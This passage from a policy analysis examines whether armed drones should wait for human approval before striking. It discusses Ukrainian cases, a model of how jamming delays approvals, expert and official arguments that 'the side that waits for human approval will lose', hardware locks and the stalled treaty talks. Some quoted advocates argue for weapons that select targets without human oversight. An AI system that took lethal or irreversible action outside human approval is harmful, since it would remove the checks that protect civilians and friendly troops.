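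Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success. CSIS says that drones with this guidance are likely to hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. According to Watling, a suitably modified armoured vehicle can survive 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones with damage that crews can repair. A skilled pilot who hits half as often but always strikes the engine might therefore destroy more vehicles than the software.

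The two studies also drew on different people. CSIS spoke to soldiers and to manufacturers, who have a reason to favour high figures for their products. Watling deliberately studied some of Ukraine's best units, whose pilots have more to lose by handing over control. An average pilot who hits 10 to 15 per cent of the time could gain a lot from the same software. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, while Alex said it takes at least three months to train a new FPV pilot to beginner level.

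Watling's evidence suggests that human control holds up where the link still works. Pilots keep steering because they hit the right spot more often that way, so commanders don't need a rule requiring it. Once jamming cuts the video, pilots have reason to rely on the software instead, since even a mediocre lock-on is better than a drone nobody can steer. Pilots have the least reason to steer by hand against air defence systems, enemy drones and jamming antennas, because the software can follow their regular outlines well. Commanders who want to hand more of the attack to software will probably start with those targets.

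Ukraine bought few AI-guided drones at first. CSIS put the 2024 order at 10,000, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both sides were adding limited machine learning to new drones, for tasks such as tracking a target and flying without GPS. The National Guard's growing use of drones controlled by cable suggests that AI guidance has not been the only response to jamming.

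CSIS concluded in March 2025 that people still made the decisions to attack and that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. More recent events, such as Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed test and the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia, make that conclusion less secure. CSIS also describes operators who can override a weapon as "in the loop", though that role is closer to "on the loop".

### When the software takes over by itself

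In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airbases in 2025, people steered the drones but did not necessarily make the final decision to strike. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes pilots flying the drones remotely towards long-range bombers. If the signal lagged, dropped out or was jammed, onboard software took over. Its developers had trained it on images of the bombers to recognise them and the best points to hit. When the camera's picture matched the stored target, the drone accelerated and struck.

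Losing contact could therefore start the handover, perhaps before the pilot had chosen an aircraft. Each drone would then have been attacking under prior authorisation, like drone B in the earlier comparison.

This was much safer than it would be in a wooded valley. A strategic bomber is enormous and looks nothing like a farm vehicle, and it was standing on a military airfield. The planners also knew where the bombers were and had time to prepare the software for a few types. Someone could still have been working on the aircraft, but probably a member of the air force.

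Ukraine's security service claimed that the drones hit 41 aircraft, while conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more. Neither figure includes a count of the drones that finished the attack without a pilot. The operation is therefore good evidence that planners were willing to rely on such a backup, but only weak evidence of how well it worked.

Ukraine's long-range drones divide the work between operator and software differently. CSIS describes the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Long-range drones like it have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. They can follow a planned route of more than 1,000 points by comparing sensor data with stored satellite and terrain data. But a person mostly controls the Lyutyi's final approach, sometimes from more than 1,250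 kilometres away and often without video. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how operators stay in contact with the drone.

This is close to DARPA's original idea, in which software does the flying and a low-bandwidth link carries the human decisions. The target is usually fixed, though, and an operator may receive a 15-to-20-page plan before the mission, with satellite images and details of the air defences, so most of the judgement happens before takeoff. A supervisor with 20 seconds to look at a pop-up target can't count on that kind of preparation.

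### Three drones and three people

The best-known Ukrainian drone groups use software from the company Swarmer. To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. Units first used it to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer usually flew three drones at once, other units had flown up to eight, and the company had tested 25.

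Small groups of drones often target trenches. One drone scouts ahead and maps a route, and two others follow with bombs. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, the operator sets the group's search zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, and can abort the mission. The drones work out when each bomber should act.

In that account, a person is in the loop and the group practises something close to deferral. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) gives the drones a larger role. After people hand over to them, the scout identifies the target and the others attack. To Vima says the operator gives the drones a zone and a command to engage once they find a position, which could fit either account. All three accounts appear to be based on the Wall Street Journal's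 reporting, so they can't confirm one another.

When the operator orders the attack matters most if jamming cuts the link after the search but before the strike. If the operator has to see the trench on video first, the bombers won't have an order to attack, but if the operator gave the order along with the zone, they could attack anyway.

Even on the stricter account, one approval can release up to 50 small bombs along the trench, 25 from each bomber, with the software choosing when to drop them. That is reasonable for a trench full of enemy soldiers, because the trench doesn't move and the operator can see its full length. It would be much less reasonable for vehicles on a road, where civilians could drive into the line of bombs after the first one falls.

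Swarmer's software cut the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. That is one person per drone with three drones, and fewer than three drones per person with eight, a lower ratio than "swarm" suggests. Only the operator gives the order to strike, however. The unit's hundred-odd missions are little evidence of how one supervisor would handle 12 requests from 12 places, because with a single scout the operator has only one video to watch.

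Relying on that video is also a weakness. Swarmer's drones may be able to communicate with one another over short links that are hard to jam, but the video still has to travel from the scout to the crew. A snapshot would suit a low-bandwidth link better, and the operator would lose less by seeing a still image of a fixed trench than of most other targets.

Newer projects reduce the crews further. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported in August that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group was assigning a single operator to a raid by five bomber drones. The aim was to save manpower, so units would still have a reason to use larger groups of drones even if the jamming stopped.

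In November, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) described a system already in use at the front, though for carrying cargo rather than for strikes. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of each flight. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of starting to use the system.

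The ministry exaggerates in saying that flying without GPS makes the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, because the operator still needs a link to steer them by hand. If five drones arrive together and the operator takes three minutes to steer each one in, the last waits 12 minutes. That may be a nuisance for a food delivery, but in that time a rocket launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel 8 kilometres. In an attack, if the operator only approved each strike and terminal guidance steered the drone in, the queue would be shorter and the drones would not need a continuous link near the target.

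Whether Ukraine already uses swarms depends largely on the definition. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that it does. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that nobody has used swarms there on any meaningful scale, and prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for what current technology can do. Both accounts could be right if a few units fly three to eight drones at a time. RUSI's term is more useful for judging human control because it draws attention to the operator.

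### A search, a report and a rocket

One of the closer tests of decisions over a jammed link used an unarmed drone, Shield AI's V-BAT. Shield AI demonstrated it in Ukraine in 2024, first at a range with seven powerful jammers running at once. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a battery of Buk surface-to-air missiles. The drone sent back the coordinates, and Ukrainian forces struck the battery with rockets.

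The aircraft could work out its position without GPS. Earlier that summer, the V-BATs in Ukraine had relied on changing frequencies and stronger transmitters to stay in contact. Like the reconnaissance drones in Corbett's example, this one did not carry out the attack itself, so people had to receive its report before anyone could attack the Buks.

This was a single success, involving one drone and one set of targets, with the company's engineers on hand to help. CSIS does not say how much time passed between the report and the strike. But the strike took place much deeper in enemy territory than most FPV strikes, at the sort of distance where a group that searches by itself would be most useful. Watling observed that Ukrainian operators close to the front can already see far more targets than they can hit. Drones that only find more targets there would lengthen the supervisor's queue without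 increasing the number destroyed.

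## What does waiting for approval cost, and will armed forces keep paying it?

The Buk battery was still in place when Ukrainian rockets arrived. Had it driven off first, the drone's search would have been wasted. Such missed chances are the main cost of deferral, and their number depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the share of the time that the link works
- *D*, the average length of an outage
- *s*, the time that the request, the decision and the answer take once there is contact
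- *T*, the time the target stays within reach

Suppose a drone finds its target at a random moment. If the link is working, which has probability *p*, the request goes out at once. If not, contact has to return within *T* − *s* to leave time for an answer. Assume that outages vary randomly in length, with the same exponential distribution as the search times in the fan-out example. The remaining wait then averages *D*, however long the outage has already lasted, and the two cases together give:

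chance of a timely approval ≈ *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − e^(−(*T* − *s*) ÷ *D*))

The formula assumes that contact, once it returns, holds until the answer gets through.

Suppose a rocket launcher stays in place for 300 seconds and an approval exchange takes 20. If the link works half the time, 99 per cent of approvals arrive in time when outages average one minute, but only 57 per cent do when outages average 30 minutes. If the link works a tenth of the time and outages average 30 minutes, 23 per cent arrive in time. Counting outages that begin while the supervisor is deciding would lower this last figure to about 21 per cent and barely change the other two.

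A commander who knows only that the link worked for half the mission therefore can't tell how many targets will escape. The length of the outages matters at least as much as availability. In the worst of the three cases, doubling the link's availability to 20 per cent would raise timely approvals from 21 per cent to about 30 per cent. Cutting the average outage to five minutes, with availability still at 10 per cent, would raise them to about 48 per cent.

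Regular contact is better still. A relay drone that climbs above the hills for half a minute every five minutes also provides a link for a tenth of the time, but if the supervisor is free, the drones get an answer about every launcher that stays for five minutes before it leaves. However, the enemy can learn the timetable and wait for the relay.

An average also doesn't show where the jamming is. Suppose five launchers stand in the open, where the link works 90 per cent of the time with one-minute outages, and five stand beside jammers, where it works 10 per cent of the time with half-hour outages. The link works half the time on average across all ten, and about six approvals arrive in time. The four missed launchers are all beside jammers and are probably the ones the enemy most wanted to protect.

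### Bridges, launchers and missiles

The formula gives very different results for different kinds of target.

| Target | Time available | Link up half the time, 1-minute outages | Link up half the time, 30-minute outages | Link up a tenth of the time, 30-minute outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge or airbase | 24 hours | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Launcher that stays 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Almost 100% | 74% | 53% |
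| Launcher that stays 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 99% | 57% | 23% |
| Incoming missile | 15 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Waiting for approval to strike a bridge has few drawbacks besides using fuel. The time available for approval depends on how long the target stays and how long the drone can keep flying, whichever is shorter. A drone that can circle for only 20 minutes therefore allows no more time for approval against a bridge than against a launcher that stays for 20 minutes, but the bridge will still be there for the next drone to strike.

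A missile flying at a kilometre a second, detected 15 kilometres from a ship, hits in 15 seconds. The supervisor would still be looking at the picture, so even a perfect link wouldn't leave time for approval. Armed forces long ago stopped requiring individual approvals for missile defence. Scharre counted more than 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire by themselves at incoming rockets and missiles while a person supervises and can intervene.

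Mobile launchers are the hard case because waiting for approval sometimes loses almost no targets and sometimes loses most of them. Whether that loss is too great depends on how many wrong strikes the wait prevents. In the earlier example, software flagged an average of 0.9 real launchers and 0.2 lorries per search. The supervisor refused strikes on half the lorries and, by mistake, on a tenth of the launchers. We assume that every strike hits and that a late approval means no strike.

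| Approval rule | Launchers hit per search | Lorries hit per search | Launchers missed for each lorry spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 0.90 | 0.20 | – |
| Approval, 99% in time | 0.80 | 0.10 | About 1 |
| Approval, 57% in time | 0.46 | 0.06 | About 3 |
| Approval, 23% in time | 0.19 | 0.02 | About 4 |

On a good link, the force misses the chance to strike about one launcher for every lorry it spares, and many commanders would accept that. On the worst link, it misses four for every lorry, and the supervisor's judgement has little to do with sparing the lorries, most of which escape because the drones hardly strike anything.

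The comparison reverses when the launcher has probably left. The software then flags an average of 0.09 launchers and 0.2 lorries, so drones that attack without approval hit about two lorries for every launcher. If they waited and no answer ever arrived, they would miss less than half a launcher for each lorry spared. Advocates of letting drones attack without approval therefore need evidence about the software's mistakes as well as about jamming, but they have mostly supplied evidence about jamming.

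### An eternity at machine speed

Some critics of human approval worry about delays much shorter than those a jammed link causes. In 2020, Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reported on DARPA and US Army simulations of a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers, reinforced by swarms of drones and ground robots. Software could organise these machines and deal with targets without further orders. An expert on the programme told an Army conference that the humans "constantly want to interrupt them".

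The expert said that sending a picture to a person and waiting for them to look at it and press a button was "an eternity at machine speed", and that a force that slowed its AI to human speed would lose.

The researchers observed the interruptions, but the defeat is a prediction, and the article doesn't report how many simulated battles were won with and without human approval. The simulation also removed the main reason for requiring approval, because the software could recognise targets in a radically simplified virtual world but cannot yet do so in the real one. If software rarely mistakes a lorry for a launcher, a person who checks its work mostly slows it down.

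The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest in a duel where each side can see the other. There, an AI that has to ask permission to shoot will lose to one that doesn't. But a launcher crew hidden under trees may not know that a drone has found it, so if a human takes 20 seconds to decide, the only risk is the small chance that the crew leaves in that time. A ship under missile attack is much closer to a duel, and so is a drone fighting another drone.

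The experts also complained that an AI under constant instruction will do only what people can think of. In hundreds of thousands of virtual fights run by an Army team, the software found tactics that surprised its developers. This is a good reason to let drones decide how to move, which deferral already allows. Deferral could still spoil a plan that needs three drones to strike in the same second, because one late answer would delay one of the strikes. The supervisor could avoid this by approving the three strikes together.

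### Forty experts and a war over Taiwan

A second argument comes from a workshop that Lee and Gunzinger (2022) describe in *The Next Frontier*. Their think tank, the Mitchell Institute, brought together more than 40 experts from the Air Force, the wider Pentagon and industry for three days. Three teams planned long-range strikes during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan: one against warships, one against mobile ballistic missile launchers in mainland China and one against a bomber base there. The scenario assumed that China would jam communications and satellite navigation early on.

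The launcher and airbase teams wanted drones with very high autonomy and had no interest in tying them to human operators. Part of the reason was that sending the drones instructions from a bomber can reveal where the bomber is, a risk that the formula leaves out. Approvals sent from the bomber could do the same, and losing a bomber and its crew would be far worse than missing a launcher.

The workshop is good evidence of what the experts wanted, but it doesn't show how many more targets their drones would have hit without approvals, because nobody compared the same mission with and without them. "Autonomy" also covered far more than strikes. In one example of the orders the experts had in mind, a drone searches for an air defence system within 500 nautical miles and reports back, and it could then wait for permission to strike.

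The airbase team's preference supports the same point. An airbase stays in place, so there is usually time to get approval for a strike. Drones attacking one need to evade fighters and missiles on their own, but that requires autonomy in flying rather than in choosing targets.

The experts also doubted that the AI they wanted would be ready soon, and acknowledged that failures could kill civilians or friendly troops. Lee said in Breaking Defense's *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key* that operating without a person in the loop is better if the force can minimise or eliminate civilian harm and friendly fire. Much of the disagreement is about whether forces can meet that condition.

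The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* goes further and calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for the island's defence in places where communications are "impossible". If that description is right, the conclusion is hard to avoid for mobile targets, because with no link *p* is zero, the outage lasts longer than any target remains available, and no request gets an answer. But the argument depends mostly on whether communications would be completely cut off.

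### The side that waits

The boldest claim is in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the retired US general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan. They expect formations of autonomous machines to coordinate faster than people can follow, and write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

Petraeus and Flanagan's best combat example is a Ukrainian attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, which used only uncrewed systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while drones watched and bombed from above. Human pilots controlled all of them and coordinated by watching shared video. Petraeus and Flanagan report that the force lost no system to Russian jamming, which they credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. The attack shows that machines can lead an assault, but it counts against the claim that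 waiting for people loses battles.

If one side's drones can act together within seconds while the other side's staff are still passing orders down the chain of command, the faster side could plausibly exploit openings that last less than a minute. Two such forces have not yet fought each other, so the claim that the slower side will lose is a forecast.

The essay's practical proposals are also milder than its slogan. Drones might attack armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor without asking for approval (prior authorisation), but would need human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school (deferral). This would concentrate human attention where a mistake is worst, but it would also give the enemy a reason to park vehicles near hospitals and jam the link.

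Petraeus and Flanagan warn of another danger of speed. If one side's machines attack and the other side's respond, the two could escalate within minutes to an exchange that no commander intended. That risk alone may justify a pause for approval in a standoff between nuclear powers.

### Everywhere, all the time?

Bradford Tousley, whose DARPA office ran CODE, did not think jamming would make human involvement impossible. He told Scharre that he expected jamming, but that "it won't be necessarily everywhere, all the time". He wanted a low-data-rate link to keep a person involved even in an intense war.

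The formula supports Tousley up to a point, because a link that returns for a few seconds every minute is enough for most launchers. But a link that works almost everywhere can still fail for half an hour over the valley where it is needed, so Tousley's reply has to be backed by measurements near defended targets. Armed forces could collect these cheaply by flying unarmed drones past jammers and recording when each break began and ended. With enough recordings, they could replace the exponential distribution with one fitted to the data.

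When asked about software that lets a swarm carry out a mission, Tousley also agreed that the swarm might carry it out against the wrong target. He worried most that the technology would develop faster than anyone could test it. He said a commander who didn't trust the system would never use it.

### A setting that someone can switch off

A drone that can find, identify and fly into a launcher is already able to attack without permission. Requiring approval then becomes a setting, as it seemed to be in CODE's video of the pop-up target. Tousley acknowledged to Scharre that whether a person would authorise every target was a "rule of engagement-dependent decision", and said the rules might be more relaxed in a war against an equally powerful enemy.

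He also insisted that the final decision belonged to humans, "period". He could hold both views because he meant the decision to send the drones on a mission, which may or may not include a decision about each target.

Robert Work, the Pentagon's second most senior civilian from 2014 to 2017, also did not rule out letting machines make lethal decisions. In a 2016 interview he said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine except for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He told Scharre that he could see the United States fielding weapons that make all their own decisions only if its adversaries did so first and gained a speed advantage. In that case, he said, "we might have to rethink our theory of the case".

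Part of this condition may already hold. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. But Work's condition also required that such weapons put the United States at a disadvantage. One Russian drone doesn't establish that, although officials who want to change the rules could easily argue that it does.

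An armed force could also keep the word "approval" but apply it more broadly. Work described firing a missile 150 nautical miles into an area where sensors had located a Russian battalion group. The missile would choose among the tanks, artillery and infantry vehicles it found. This is prior authorisation, but Work said a person would still be in the loop because somebody had launched the missile and specified the types of target.

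Work expected that as onboard computers improved, such weapons would be allowed to search larger areas, within limits set by the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Approval to strike one truck could become approval to strike targets across a valley, and later a district, without any change in official statements about human control. Deferral seems more likely to end this way than through a public decision to abolish it.

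Defensive weapons could also lead armed forces to stop waiting for approval. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, told Scharre about riding in an Israeli tank whose Trophy system automatically intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade. Kendall wondered about also shooting back automatically at whoever had fired. That might prevent a second shot, but the system would then kill people as well as destroy grenades, and a bystander might be standing next to the shooter.

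Kendall had also served with Hawk air defence missiles during the Cold War. They had an automatic mode that, he said, "we never used", although he could imagine an emergency in which soldiers would turn it on. Soldiers can leave such a mode off for years, but Kendall's unit never faced a mass attack, which would have tested its restraint.

Political pressure now favours more autonomy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The administration's budget request included $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare (Small Wars Journal, 2026, *Petraeus*). In March, Petraeus and Flanagan had complained that no major command was responsible for working out how autonomous formations should fight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal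 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on the first deadlines for it.

None of this removes an approval requirement by itself. But with money and a dedicated command, more people will have the job of making autonomous weapons work, and approvals will often be the slowest part of the system. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst quoted in Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026), calls it "a slippery slope" because taking humans out of the loop is so appealing.

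### Why commanders might leave it on

Commanders have both selfish and principled reasons to keep approvals. An officer who sends out drones that choose their own targets is answerable for strikes the officer never saw. When drones wait for approval, there is a record of who approved which target and on what evidence. That record can protect an officer who acted carefully, though it can also expose carelessness.

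Trust may matter more. The soldiers in the DARPA and Army simulations kept interrupting their robots even though the software was meant to work without them. The experts saw this as a fault to train out of people, but it is also slight evidence that soldiers won't readily give up control. One bad friendly-fire incident would make them even less willing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that trust will decide how widely armed forces use AI, and that carelessly handing lethal decisions to AI could discourage them from adopting it. On that view, requiring human approval may help get drones into service.

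Allies also have a say, because the United States would fight far from home. Lee and Gunzinger noted in 2022 that only two American bases, both in Japan, were close enough for the most advanced US fighters to reach the Taiwan Strait without refuelling in the air. Their workshop teams also preferred to base drones close to the fighting. A host government that objected to unsupervised strikes could refuse to let drones take off from its territory to carry them out, though it might object less if it was under attack itself.

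The law supports human approval less strongly than many people assume. Lee and Gunzinger point out that no American or international law specifically bans weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The laws of war still require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Sending drones with a high error rate into a busy valley may break those rules, but sending them against warships far from any civilian vessel probably wouldn't, and the law wouldn't require a separate approval for each ship.

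These reasons suggest that armed forces will keep requiring human approval longest where the delay matters least. They can wait for approval to strike bridges and airbases, and they have already stopped requiring it for incoming missiles. The reasons to keep requiring it for mobile launchers beside jammers are strongest in peacetime and small wars, and weakest in the kind of war that DARPA designed CODE for.

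### Locks, logs and tests

A hardware lock could make the approval requirement harder to switch off. A separate chip would control the circuit that fires the warhead. It would close the circuit only for an approval that passes the random-number check described earlier and carries a signature that only the supervisor's station can create. Changing the drone's main software would not be enough to let it attack without approval, and nobody could sign the approval hours before take-off.

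This would stop a unit that was in a hurry, or a hacker who had taken over the flight computer, but not the government that owns the drone. The chip can check a signature but can't verify that a person looked at the picture, so the supervisor's computer could sign every request automatically. A government could also order the next batch of drones without the chip.

Suppliers can try to use contracts to stop customers from changing the setting. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. But a customer as large as the Pentagon can look for another supplier or build its own software.

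The US Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how the software selected targets. It would also set up a repository for failures and near misses.

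Those requirements fit a person in the loop no better than a person on the loop, whose veto can be blocked by jamming. The draft flatly prohibits using the technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee evidently chose not to write an absolute rule for other strikes. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

Records would still help investigators, who could compare the time of each approval with the time of each strike to find supervisors who approved everything in two seconds, or drones that never requested approval. But a one-way attack drone destroys its own memory when it hits. The supervisor's computer keeps a copy of the request and the answer only if the link works, so the strikes with the least human control would leave the fewest records. Other drones in the group could bring back copies if they survive.

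Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Those tests could compare how the weapons perform with and without approvals, a comparison missing from CODE's published results. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Frequent updates also complicate testing. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, and Lee and Gunzinger want American combat units to receive improvements continuously. A six-month test would then certify a version that soldiers had stopped using months earlier. A workable rule might clear most updates quickly but require a new review for any change to what the drone may attack, or to what it does when a request for approval goes unanswered.

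### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

An international treaty could bind governments in a way their own rules cannot. The United Nations had hoped for one on autonomous weapons by 2026. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already limits arms such as blinding lasers. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

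The conference works by consensus, so 98 supporters were not enough. The text began as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which most states backed, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how American and Russian delegates gradually cut back the text during the week. Russia reportedly said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

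By 3:30 a.m. on the final Saturday, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text, and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force undecided. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

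Verification would be difficult even if they did, because a drone would look the same whether it attacked autonomously or under an operator's control. Just Security recounts a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that government forces used in Libya's civil war. A UN report in 2021 described it attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

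Inspectors can count missiles to see whether a country has too many, but the country can change a drone's approval setting in seconds after they leave. Inspectors could at least examine a hardware lock, if a treaty required one and governments let them open the drones.
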